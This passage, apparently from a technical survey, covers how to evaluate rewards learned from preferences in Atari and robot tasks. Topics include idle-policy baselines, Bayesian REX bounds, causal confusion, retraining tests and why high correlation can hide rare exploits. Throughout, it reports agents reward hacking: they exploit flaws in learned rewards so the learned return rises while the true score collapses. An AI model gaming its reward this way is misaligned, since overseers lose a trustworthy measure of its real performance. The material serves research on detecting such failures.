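| Does nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 24.7 | 0 |

The learned Beam Rider reward tracks more than survival time. It gives the idle policy about a twelfth as much per step as policy A, and across all five policies, learned reward per step and true score per step correlate at 0.96. The idle policy had a higher total reward only because it collected its small per-step reward for 34 times as many steps as policy D.

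In Seaquest, the learned reward per step was almost the same for every policy, including the one that did nothing. But over whole episodes, the predictions for policies A to D correlated with the score at 0.999, slightly higher than in Beam Rider. An experimenter could not have told from this correlation alone that the reward was close to a constant.

One of the researchers also recorded eight games of Space Invaders, playing each in a different way. Over whole games, the predicted returns correlate at 0.92 with game length and 0.74 with score, by the same calculation as before. In one game, the player hid behind a barrier without firing and scored no points, but the predicted return was the second highest of the eight, at 83.0. In another, the player shot only the aliens in the second and fourth columns and scored 315 points, and the predicted return was 56.2.

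Brown, Coleman and colleagues then used only the first 600 steps of each game. The three highest-scoring games now had the three highest predicted returns, and hiding fell to fifth of seven. The comparison is not exact, because the listed scores are for whole games. A large survival bonus also remained, since firing without hitting anything received a predicted return of 30.0 over the 600 steps, compared with 47.8 for playing well.

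Using equal windows also discards some evidence. The eighth recording, in which the player sought out enemy fire, was too short to include at 266 steps, but dying early is the main flaw in that way of playing. Whole-episode results are therefore still worth reporting alongside the windowed ones.

Where the windows start also matters. A model might give more reward to screens from late in a game, which the T-REX rule for choosing pairs of snippets encourages. If the windows for good players come from later in their games than those for weak players, the good players will have an advantage even when all windows are the same length. Starting every window the same number of steps into the game removes this advantage.

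### A baseline that knows only the length

An experimenter who has recorded whole episodes can also calculate the correlation between episode length and true score without extra data, and report it beside the correlation between learned return and true score. If the two correlations are as close as 0.998 and 0.997, the comparison does not show that the learned return tracks the score any better than episode length does.

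A more demanding check is to train a new agent with a reward of +1 on every step, so that it is rewarded only for surviving. Brown, Goo and Niekum did this for D-REX, keeping the rest of the set-up the same, because they were concerned that the sigmoid's positive output might be all an agent needed to do well.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX reward | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
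| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

Agents trained on the constant reward beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and reached about three quarters of the D-REX agent's score in each. Beating the demonstrator in those games is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what the demonstrator was trying to do. The exact size of D-REX's lead is uncertain because its scores are the best of three training runs.

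Enduro and Seaquest are much better tests. According to Brown, Goo and Niekum, a player can make an episode last indefinitely in either game by doing nothing, so an agent can maximise survival time without learning to play. The D-REX agents' scores of 247.9 in Enduro and 801 in Seaquest must therefore have come from something in the learned reward other than survival time. In Pong, the constant reward did better than the learned one, though both agents lost.

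### A policy that does nothing

Scoring an idle policy with the reward model takes much less compute than training an agent, and it directly tests whether the model overvalues survival. Brown, Coleman and colleagues did this in five games.

| Game | Steps the idle policy survived | Predicted return: policy A | Predicted return: policy D | Predicted return: idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 17.1 | 57.6 | 102.5 |
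| Breakout | 7,000 | 1.5 | 13.9 | 41.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 324.7 | 526.2 | 245.9 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 24.3 | 55.8 | 2,471.6 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 45.1 | 150.5 | 18.8 |

The idle policy scored nothing in any of these games, yet it had a higher predicted return than all four playing policies in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, it could not lose a ball because it never released one.

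The idle policy is a weak test in Space Invaders because the aliens soon kill a player who stands still, so the reward model could rank it last from episode length alone. A policy that survives without scoring, such as the player who hid behind a barrier for 938 steps, is a better test. In Enduro, the idle policy lasted exactly as long as policy A, 3,322 steps, so length cannot explain its lower predicted reward.

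Examples of doing nothing are also easy to add to the training data, which makes the test less informative. Brown, Goo and Niekum found that without idle examples, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. They added four idle recordings of 500 steps for each game and ranked them below everything else. A model trained this way may give a motionless player a low reward but still reward longer games, so the test needs an agent that moves and survives without scoring. An earlier version of Bayesian REX accidentally produced one in Beam Rider. The agent alternated between pressing left and right, which kept the ship between two lanes of enemy fire, and it survived for a very long time while scoring almost nothing.

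### Play staged to look right

A reward model could pass all of these checks by rewarding movement and gunfire instead of points. Testing this requires recordings of play that looks right but scores few points. The researcher who recorded the Space Invaders games also made such recordings for Beam Rider and Enduro, keeping those for each game the same length.

| Game | How the person played | True score | Predicted return |
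|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Well | 1,092 | 12.4 |
| Beam Rider | Badly, but trying | 396 | 10.7 |
| Beam Rider | Moving and firing, but avoiding hits | 176 | 8.4 |
| Beam Rider | Not firing, and seeking enemy bullets | 0 | 6.6 |
| Enduro | Well | 177 | 246.7 |
| Enduro | Passing cars, then letting them pass | 44 | 230.0 |
| Enduro | Staying beside the last car | 0 | 190.8 |
| Enduro | Driving fast and ramming cars | 0 | 148.4 |

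The predictions put the recordings in the right order in both games. The third Beam Rider recording matters most, because it has nearly everything a good game has except the hits. Brown, Coleman and colleagues take its low prediction as evidence that the model rewards destroying enemies and avoiding fire rather than simply flying around and shooting. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on one recording of each kind, and random guessing would order four recordings correctly one time in 24.

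The gaps in predicted return are less reassuring because they are much smaller than the gaps in score. The worst Beam Rider recording earned no points but still received 53 percent of the best one's predicted return. In Enduro, passing cars and then letting them pass back earned a quarter of the points of good driving but 93 percent of its predicted return. An agent that learned this behavior more easily than good driving would lose little learned reward by settling for it.

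The Enduro predictions for people also seem low compared with those for agents. Policy A averaged 7.3 points and had a predicted return of 324.7, while the person who drove well scored 177 and had a predicted return of 246.7. If the same sampled rewards produced both figures, the learned reward ranked players correctly within each group but not between people and agents. Staged recordings should therefore be compared with a genuine attempt by the same player.

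### A range of plausible rewards and its lower bound

The predicted returns above are averages over many rewards. Bayesian REX first trains a network to describe each screen $s$ with 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$, using the ranked recordings and several additional tasks. One of these tasks is predicting how many steps separate two screens, which pushes the network to encode elapsed time. In Breakout, the researchers saw that many of the 64 numbers tracked elapsed time.

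The method then freezes the network and defines the reward as a weighted sum, $w \cdot \phi(s)$. If $\Phi_i$ is the sum of $\phi(s)$ over recording $i$, its return is $w \cdot \Phi_i$. For any weights $w$, multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the ranked pairs gives the probability of the whole set of rankings.

A sampling program makes small random changes to the weights and tends to keep those that explain the rankings well. The weights it visits form a sample from the posterior, the range of rewards that remain plausible given the rankings. Because the sums $\Phi_i$ only need to be calculated once, 100,000 samples take about five minutes on a laptop.

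Each sampled reward gives a different predicted return for a policy. The 5th-percentile bound is the value that 95 percent of these returns exceed. With 100 sampled rewards, it would be roughly the fifth-lowest return. A high average with a very low bound means the policy's predicted return is far below average under some plausible rewards.

| Game | 5th-percentile bound: policy A | 5th-percentile bound: policy D | 5th-percentile bound: idle |
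|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 48.2 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 10.8 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

In Beam Rider, the bound revealed the problem with the idle policy, which had ranked first by average. The sampled rewards differed only slightly for each idle step, but the differences added up over 99,994 steps. The bound was −1,557.1, or about −0.016 per step. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the idle policy already ranked last by average, so the bound added little.

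The method fails on Seaquest. At least 95 percent of the sampled rewards gave the idle policy a return above 842.5, far more than any policy that played the game received. The bound can reveal a mistake only if some of the plausible rewards don't share it, and none of the 12 ranked recordings provided evidence against a survival bonus.

In Breakout, the idle policy's bound was still slightly above policy A's, and the bound was also misleadingly low for a policy that played well. That policy, trained on the single most probable reward, scored 401, while the best of the 12 recordings scored 32. The policy's average predicted return was 98.2, but its bound was −370.2, far below the idle policy's. Brown, Coleman and colleagues suggest that the bound was so low because nobody in the recordings had hit the top layers of bricks, so the rankings left open the possibility that only the lower layers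 should be hit. A low bound can mean that a policy is exploiting the reward, or only that it plays in a way the recordings never showed.

A person watching the two Breakout policies can easily tell which is better. The researchers added one recording of each to the original 12, ranked the good policy's game first and the idle one last, and ran the sampling again. The good policy's bound rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one idle recording of 3,000 steps lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2. These corrections are useful, but the model had trained on examples of the policies being evaluated, so they don't show that it would detect a new exploit. The Seaquest reward also remained poor at ranking real play. Policy D scored more than policy B, 887.6 points to 827.2, but had a lower predicted return, 3.2 to 3.7.

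The bound can also be too high for a policy trained on the learned reward. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a bound of 19.5, while an agent trained on the Bayesian REX reward earned 649 points and had a bound of 38.1. The agent that moved left and right between the lanes earned 2.2 points and had a bound of 10.2. The method therefore ranked the obvious exploit last, but it ranked the weaker of the two real players first. All three recordings were the same length, so survival time can't explain the ranking.

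Two methods that need less computation to produce a range of rewards had different weaknesses. The average prediction from an ensemble of five T-REX networks ranked the idle policy below all four playing policies in every game. But in Seaquest the ensemble also ranked policy A above the three better ones, and an agent trained on its reward scored zero. Dropout, which produces varied predictions by switching off random parts of one network, gave the idle policy a low bound in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but a very high one in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest.

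### What saliency maps can show

The checks so far use only the rewards the model assigns to recordings. A saliency map shows which parts of a screen most affect the model's output. Blurring one region at a time produced the map that revealed the Seaquest model's dependence on the score display. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* also uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a single pixel changes slightly. It recommends saliency maps mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which the researchers test by giving the model screens they have altered by hand.

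One experiment used a small grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The reward model received the screen before and after each move. The gradients showed that its output depended little on the first screen, although the true reward depends on where the goal was before the agent covered it. The researchers guessed that the output depended only on whether a goal was visible after the move. When they removed the goal from the screen, the model output a value near 1. They then added a second goal, and the output fell to about 0 even when the agent had just reached the first.

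On ordinary play, this reward closely matched the true one, so a scatterplot would have shown almost nothing wrong. Agents trained on it also did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the grid with two goals. The researchers point out that the learned reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that erased the goals, because the agent would head straight for that object.

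Brown, Goo and Niekum made similar maps for D-REX by masking small squares of the screen. In Seaquest, the screen with the lowest reward showed the submarine one frame before a shark hit it, and the map highlighted the submarine and nearby enemies. They take this as evidence that the model had learned more than a bonus for survival. Other maps are harder to interpret. In Enduro, the model gave its highest reward to a screen where the lighting changed as the car entered a new section of track, so it may have been partly measuring how far the race had gone. In Pong, the model responded to marks outside the playing field as well as to the ball and paddles.

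A map cannot reveal a constant survival bonus. If the model adds 0.02 to every step's reward, masking part of the screen doesn't change the 0.02, so the map shows only what the rest of the reward responds to. Maps also don't show whether a change in reward matters to the agent. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* notes that multiplying every reward by a large number changes the output enormously but leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the output only slightly but can alter the policy substantially.

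### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Relying on survival time is one case of causal confusion, a broader problem in which a model relies on something that accompanies success in the training data but doesn't cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a related example from the game CoinRun, where the coin was always to the right during training, so agents could confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Those agents were trained on the true reward, whereas in reward learning the learned reward itself reflects the confusion.

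Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks, which were reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 synthetic comparisons, tested it on pairs from separate recordings, and trained an agent on the learned reward.

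| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success rate: learned reward | Success rate: true reward | Learned return of each agent (learned / true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column compares the learned returns of the agent trained on the learned reward and the agent trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward failed but had the higher learned return. Poor training therefore can't explain its failure, because it had found behaviour that earned more of the learned reward.

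In the feeding task, almost every recording showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it scored positions behind the head, where the distance was negative, higher than the mouth itself. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. The trained robot folded its arm and spun at speeds not found in any recording, so a small learned reward for speed produced a large return.

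Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. The nearest equivalent in Atari is to cover parts of the screen that change with good play but don't earn points, such as the level number. But covering too much can be just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the success rate fell from 97 percent to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99 percent of the time. Hiding the oxygen meter in Seaquest carries a similar risk.

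Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour. When the preference labels contained errors and other noise, some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5 percent that had trained on fewer comparisons. The validation pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs, so a shortcut that worked on one set also worked on the other. Testing for a suspected shortcut therefore requires recordings in which it does not track the score. For survival time, these could be long games with few points and short games with many.

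## Training an agent on the learned reward and tracking both scores

Training an agent on the learned reward can reveal errors that don't show up in recordings, because the agent tries things for millions of steps and repeats whatever raises its learned return. Most research on reward learning relies on some version of this test, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. If the agent does badly in the game, logging its learned return alongside the score shows whether it failed to earn the learned reward or earned plenty of it without scoring.

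### Running the test

The experimenter freezes the reward model, starts a new agent with random weights and trains it on the model's output. The emulator records the game's score, which the agent never sees. At regular intervals the agent plays several full games, and the experimenter totals the learned reward and the game score over them, giving two curves to compare.

| Learned return | True return | Likeliest explanation |
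|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The learned reward has been good enough for this agent so far |
| Rises | Falls, or stops early | The agent is exploiting an error in the learned reward |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | The agent has failed to optimise the learned reward |

The curves need separate vertical axes because the learned reward has no natural units. They are also easier to read if the reward model is frozen, because otherwise a rise in learned return may come from a change in the model rather than in the play. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their model every 100,000 agent steps, so learned returns from different stages of one run are not in the same units. Saving the games and scoring them all with the final model would fix this.

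The final true score matters as much as the peak. An experimenter who can see the true score could stop training at the peak and report a good result, but someone who needs reward learning because they have no true score would not know when to stop.

### A frozen model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on their nine games. They took the reward model from the best run with the full set of labels, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback (labels that keep arriving during training), even though it had a fully trained reward model from the start and the original agent had begun with a poor one. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

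In the published curves for those three games, the learned return rises sharply while the game score falls sharply. The agent had found behaviour to which the reward model gave too much reward, and further training made the agent better at that behaviour.

The scatterplots had shown little sign of this problem, even in Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward learned from synthetic labels had matched the score. They covered only the play of the agent that had trained alongside the reward model. A new agent starts untrained and can take a different route, through situations that no label covers.

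Choosing the best run makes the three failures more informative, because these reward models had already trained a successful agent. They weren't necessarily the best reward models, since a run can also score highest because its agent had a lucky start.

### Labels from early play only

Christiano and colleagues tested a different kind of fixed feedback. They collected about 5,000 synthetic labels at the beginning of training and none afterwards, so the reward model was never trained on skilled play. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

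They explain that a model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, a beginner loses nearly every rally, so the early clips contain many lost points and few won ones. Suppose the model gives −1 for a lost point and nothing for a won one. An agent that wins 21 to 0 then has a learned return of zero, and so does an agent that keeps one rally going forever, so the learned reward gives the agent no reason to finish the rally.

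In this case, the game score rises from about −21 to about zero and levels off, while the learned return reaches its maximum. An experimenter who looks only for a falling score would miss the problem.

### How new labels close a loophole

With online feedback, clips of an exploit soon get sent for labelling, and the new labels correct the reward model. A frozen model gets no such correction. Suppose the model gives an exploit clip a total of 3 and an ordinary clip a total of 1. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts an 88 percent chance that the labeller will prefer the exploit. If the ordinary clip earned more points, the labeller prefers it instead, and the loss is 2.13, compared with 0.13 if the prediction had been correct. Training on this label lowers the exploit clip's total and raises the ordinary clip's. A tie also narrows the gap, because the loss on a tie is lowest when the two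 totals are equal.

The speed of the correction depends on how often the exploit appears among the labelled clips. Ibarz and colleagues requested labels at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far. For their 6,300 labels after the initial batch, this works out at about 53 comparisons per 100,000 steps early in training and five at the end. Since they picked clips at random, an exploit that fills a tenth of the agent's late play would appear in about one comparison every 100,000 steps. One that fills a hundredth would appear about once in a million steps. People also label more slowly than a program. The human labels arrived in batches about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps between batches.

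Ibarz and colleagues saw the true game score drop for a while during online training as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. But they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari.

Ibarz and colleagues kept every label, while Christiano and colleagues trained on only the latest 3,000 so that new labels would carry enough weight. Discarding old labels suits an agent that no longer plays as it did early in training, but it could handicap a new agent, which has to start with that kind of play.

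### Rewards that work only for their own agent

Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in PointMaze, the simulated task in which a moving point has to get around a wall. AIRL is a relative of GAIL that trains a reward and an agent together from demonstrations. The researchers then trained new agents on each finished reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

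| Reward | Agent trained alongside it | New agent | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preferences | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, position only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, position and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The agents trained alongside the AIRL rewards did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same learned rewards failed badly. Mirage had looked almost perfect on expert recordings, but it also failed as soon as an agent trained on it. Retraining exposed errors that did not show up in the original agents' performance or in the tests on recordings.

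McKinney and colleagues found that a reward model can be worse even when the original agent, trained while the reward was being learned, is better. In HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, they varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training produced better original agents but worse new ones. At 8 million steps, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. They suspect that the reward model had too few examples of the change from bad running to good, which matter most for training a new agent.

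The researchers also averaged several reward models in a small world of two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely went outside it, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave high values to places there. Some of the new agents trained on single models did much better than the originals, but almost as many scored close to zero. When the researchers averaged five models, those high values shrank and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one model or five, so the difference was not visible in their scores.

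These tasks are far simpler than Atari, and the effect of longer training did not appear in the small tabular worlds. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, so it is unclear whether an ensemble would have prevented some of their frozen-model failures.

### Four causes of a low score

Each of the four possible causes of a low score has its own control.

| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The reward model fits its labels poorly | With synthetic labels, compare the loss with its minimum and the learned return with the score |
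| The agent fails to maximise the learned reward | Check whether any other agent gets a higher learned return |
| The labels contain mistakes | Add mistakes to synthetic labels at the rate seen in people |
| The labeller judges by a different standard from the score | Compare human labels with synthetic ones that contain the same share of mistakes |

To check for poor optimisation, the experimenter can train a second agent on the true score and add up the learned reward over its games. If the second agent gets a higher learned return than the agent trained on the learned reward, the first agent was poorly optimised. If it gets a lower one, weak optimisation is an unlikely explanation for the first agent's low true score. Tien and colleagues compared learned returns this way in robot tasks, and their results suggested that the problem was the learned reward.

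Ibarz and colleagues ruled out poor fit in most games because the learned returns aligned with the game score. The frozen-model experiment shows the limit of that reasoning, since a model can fit its labels well and still assign the wrong rewards to play the labels didn't cover. A new agent's score depends on both the model's fit to its labels and its accuracy on play outside them.

### Comparing with agents trained on the true score

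An agent trained on the true score with the same algorithm shows roughly what the algorithm can achieve in a game. By this standard, agents trained on the learned rewards of Ibarz and colleagues fell far short in Breakout and Seaquest but did better in Pong.

They warn that this comparison is unequal because their labels covered so little of the agent's experience. They say an agent that saw the true reward on only 1 percent of its steps would do very poorly. A large gap therefore reflects scarce feedback as well as any flaw in the method.

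An agent trained on the learned reward can outscore one trained on the true score, as happened in Pong. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in their robot tasks, where agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. This may also explain the Pong result, since the true reward in Pong arrives only at the end of a rally.

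To compare results across games, researchers usually rescale each score $s$ as

$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0},$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores that count as 0 and 1. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual choice in Atari, which sets a random player at 0 and an average human at 1. Ibarz and colleagues set the random player at 0 and their own best result in each game at 1, so a value of 1 can still be a poor score. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, place an existing reference policy at 0 and an agent trained on the true reward at 1.

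The choice of reference score can change how good a result looks. In Enduro, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 1,200, the human demonstrations averaged 641, and the agent trained on the true reward scored 1,930. If zero points counts as 0, the first agent gets 1.87 on a scale where the human average is 1, and 0.62 on a scale where the true-reward agent's score is 1. It played better than the person but scored over a third less than the same algorithm did with the true reward. The second scale is more informative for judging a learned reward. It can also handle negative scores if the lowest possible score is used as the zero point. In Pong, where the lowest score is −21, the agents scored 19 with the learned reward and 11 with the true reward, which gives 40/32, or 1.25.

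### When the agent's score misleads

Gleave and colleagues point out that the rollout method can reject a good learned reward when the algorithm fails to optimise it. In the 2017 Enduro experiment, even the agent trained on the true score played badly, so the true score would have looked like a poor reward by this test. Trying a second algorithm is a useful check.

The method can also fail to detect a bad reward, as in their example with outcomes A, B and C. Suppose the true rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and the learned rewards are 10, 0 and 5. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so its learned and true returns are both 10 and the test doesn't detect the error. Over all three outcomes, though, the two rewards have a correlation of only 0.5. If A becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the learned reward goes to C and earns a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 5 at B.

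Changing the environment might reveal this error, but more training in the same environment won't, because the agent has no reason to leave A. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in PointMaze for this reason, and an Atari experimenter could start the agent from unusual positions or alter the game.

### Few runs and best runs

Two agents trained on the same reward can get very different scores because they start from different random weights and explore differently. Ibarz and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, mostly averaged three runs. This variation may explain some odd results. For example, without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 5,800 in Q\*bert with 6,800 labels but 7,800 with half as many.

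Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs at random. The median score across games varied so much between sets that researchers comparing algorithms on a few runs could easily pick the wrong one as better. Reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs, far more than most researchers can run.

Reporting only the best result biases the score upward. If run scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 300, the best of three runs averages about 1,250. Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of reporting had probably reversed the ranking of two methods, CURL and DER. CURL had appeared to beat DER in an evaluation that used CURL's maximum scores. When they evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL.

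"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It also recommends a confidence interval from bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the runs at random within each game and recalculates the result. These intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

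The interquartile mean can leave out a rare collapse, which may be the most important result of this test. Suppose eight agents reach a normalised score of 0.9 and a ninth exploits the reward and gets −1. The mean is 0.69, but the interquartile mean is 0.9. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports such a case with a frozen reward model in a simulated task. In one run, the agent's performance collapsed while its predicted return rose far above any return it could have achieved. The effect on the average over all runs was small and not significant.

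Three runs can also miss such a collapse. If one agent in ten exploits the reward, there is a 73 percent chance that none of three will. Plotting both curves for every run requires no extra training and keeps the failures visible. Training several agents on each of several reward models, as McKinney and colleagues did, can also help distinguish an unlucky agent from a bad reward. They trained five agents on each of ten reward models per setting, so the 50 runs are not 50 independent tests of reward learning.

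### Online feedback in later experiments

The conclusion that online feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari is based on a few runs of each of nine games. Recent studies outside Atari partly support it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small language models over four rounds. In each round, they collected new preferences on the current model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. A much larger reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the true reward. In the first round, long training drove the true reward below zero. Later rounds avoided this collapse and narrowed the gap between the learned and true rewards, but the gains shrank after about three rounds and some gap remained after the fourth.

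Keeping the labels from every round worked best. Restarting the language model from its original state each round also worked better than continuing from the latest version, which often could not recover after exploiting an early reward model. The Atari agents in the 2017 and 2018 experiments trained continuously. If an Atari agent does not improve after new labels have corrected the reward, training a new agent on the corrected reward would show whether the old agent's earlier training is the cause.

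New feedback also has to come from a source that doesn't share the error. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* studies agents whose observed reward includes a bonus for unwanted behaviour. Its method uses a gate to filter the new experiences the agent learns from. To test whether the gate was necessary, the researchers removed it and froze the reward model after early training, because a model that kept learning would have fitted the unwanted bonus. The frozen model was enough where it already captured the true reward, but in one environment removing the gate led to reward hacking and collapse. In Atari, synthetic labels come from the game score, so they can correct any exploit that lowers the score, whereas a person who misjudges the exploit would reinforce it.

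### Repairing a reward and retraining

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use preferences to correct a faulty reward written by a person. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid, a sprinkler can make dry tomatoes look watered, and the faulty reward then counts them as watered.

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ to the original reward. In each round, it trains an agent on the corrected reward and asks for comparisons between that agent's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then fits $g$ by minimising

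$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{avg}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{avg}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right].$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The first average covers pairs the original reward ranked correctly and discourages any change to their rewards. The second covers pairs the original reward ranked wrongly. It discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the other trajectory's reward. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink over the rounds.

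A simplified version of an example in the paper shows why this helps. Three doors have true rewards of 0, 10 and 5, but the faulty reward gives them 10, 8 and 5. The agent picks door 1, the reference policy picks door 3, and the labeller prefers door 3. Training with the ordinary preference loss could raise door 3's reward above 10, and the agent would then never try door 2. Lowering door 1's reward below 5 instead sends the next agent to door 2, which has the highest true reward. The method can still fail if the faulty reward undervalues the best option too much. If it had given door 2 a reward of 3, the agent would have moved to door 3 and stayed there.

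The repaired rewards performed as well as or better than every alternative tested, including the approach of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a reward from scratch using online comparisons. In several tasks, agents trained with that approach alternated between improving and getting worse as more preferences came in, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. This is further evidence that continuing feedback doesn't guarantee steady progress.

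Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the retraining test, citing the failures that McKinney and colleagues had found. They trained new agents with different random seeds on the finished rewards for traffic, pandemic rules and insulin, and all three rewards produced near-optimal behaviour. When they trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. For someone testing a reward, though, the insulin result is a reason to train for longer, because stopping at that number of steps would have missed the failure.

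## Why high correlation does not guarantee a good policy

A correlation coefficient weights each kind of behaviour by how often it appears in the recordings. Training instead pushes the agent toward whatever behaviour has the highest learned return, however rare it was in the recordings. A learned reward that greatly overvalues a rare behaviour can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the game score and still train the agent to adopt that behaviour. This may be why the learned return rose while the game score fell in the frozen-model runs on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

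This problem is a case of distribution shift, because training the policy changes the mix of behaviour that the reward model has to score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that a learned reward should be measured by the value of the policy it produces, not just by its prediction error on the original data.

### One behaviour in a million

Suppose that the true return of recorded behaviour is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and that the learned return equals the true return except for one behaviour in a million, which has a true return of 0 and a learned return of 20.

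The true returns have a variance of 10. The learned return is off by 20 in one case in a million, so the mean squared error is 0.0004. For a rare error like this one, the Pearson correlation is approximately

$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{2 \times \text{variance}} = 1 - \frac{0.0004}{20} = 0.99998.$$

An agent that maximises the learned return chooses the exception because 20 is more than 10, and it earns no points. Choosing at random would have earned 5 points on average.

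The experimenter would almost certainly not foresee this. A set of 1,000 recordings has one chance in a thousand of including the exception, and without it the measured correlation is exactly 1. The experimenter would need about three million recordings for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once.

The next table varies how common the bad behaviour is and how much the model overrates it. Each cell gives the correlation.

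| Learned return of the bad behaviour | One in a million | One in 10,000 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.99999 | 0.9994 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.99998 | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.12 |

The agent makes the same disastrous choice in all twelve cases. The correlation falls with the frequency of the error and the square of its size, but the agent's choice depends only on whether the bad behaviour's learned return exceeds 10. If that return were 9 and the behaviour made up one recording in 100, the correlation would be 0.96 and the agent would choose a behaviour worth 10 points. This reward would be better to train on than one with a higher correlation that leads to the disastrous choice.

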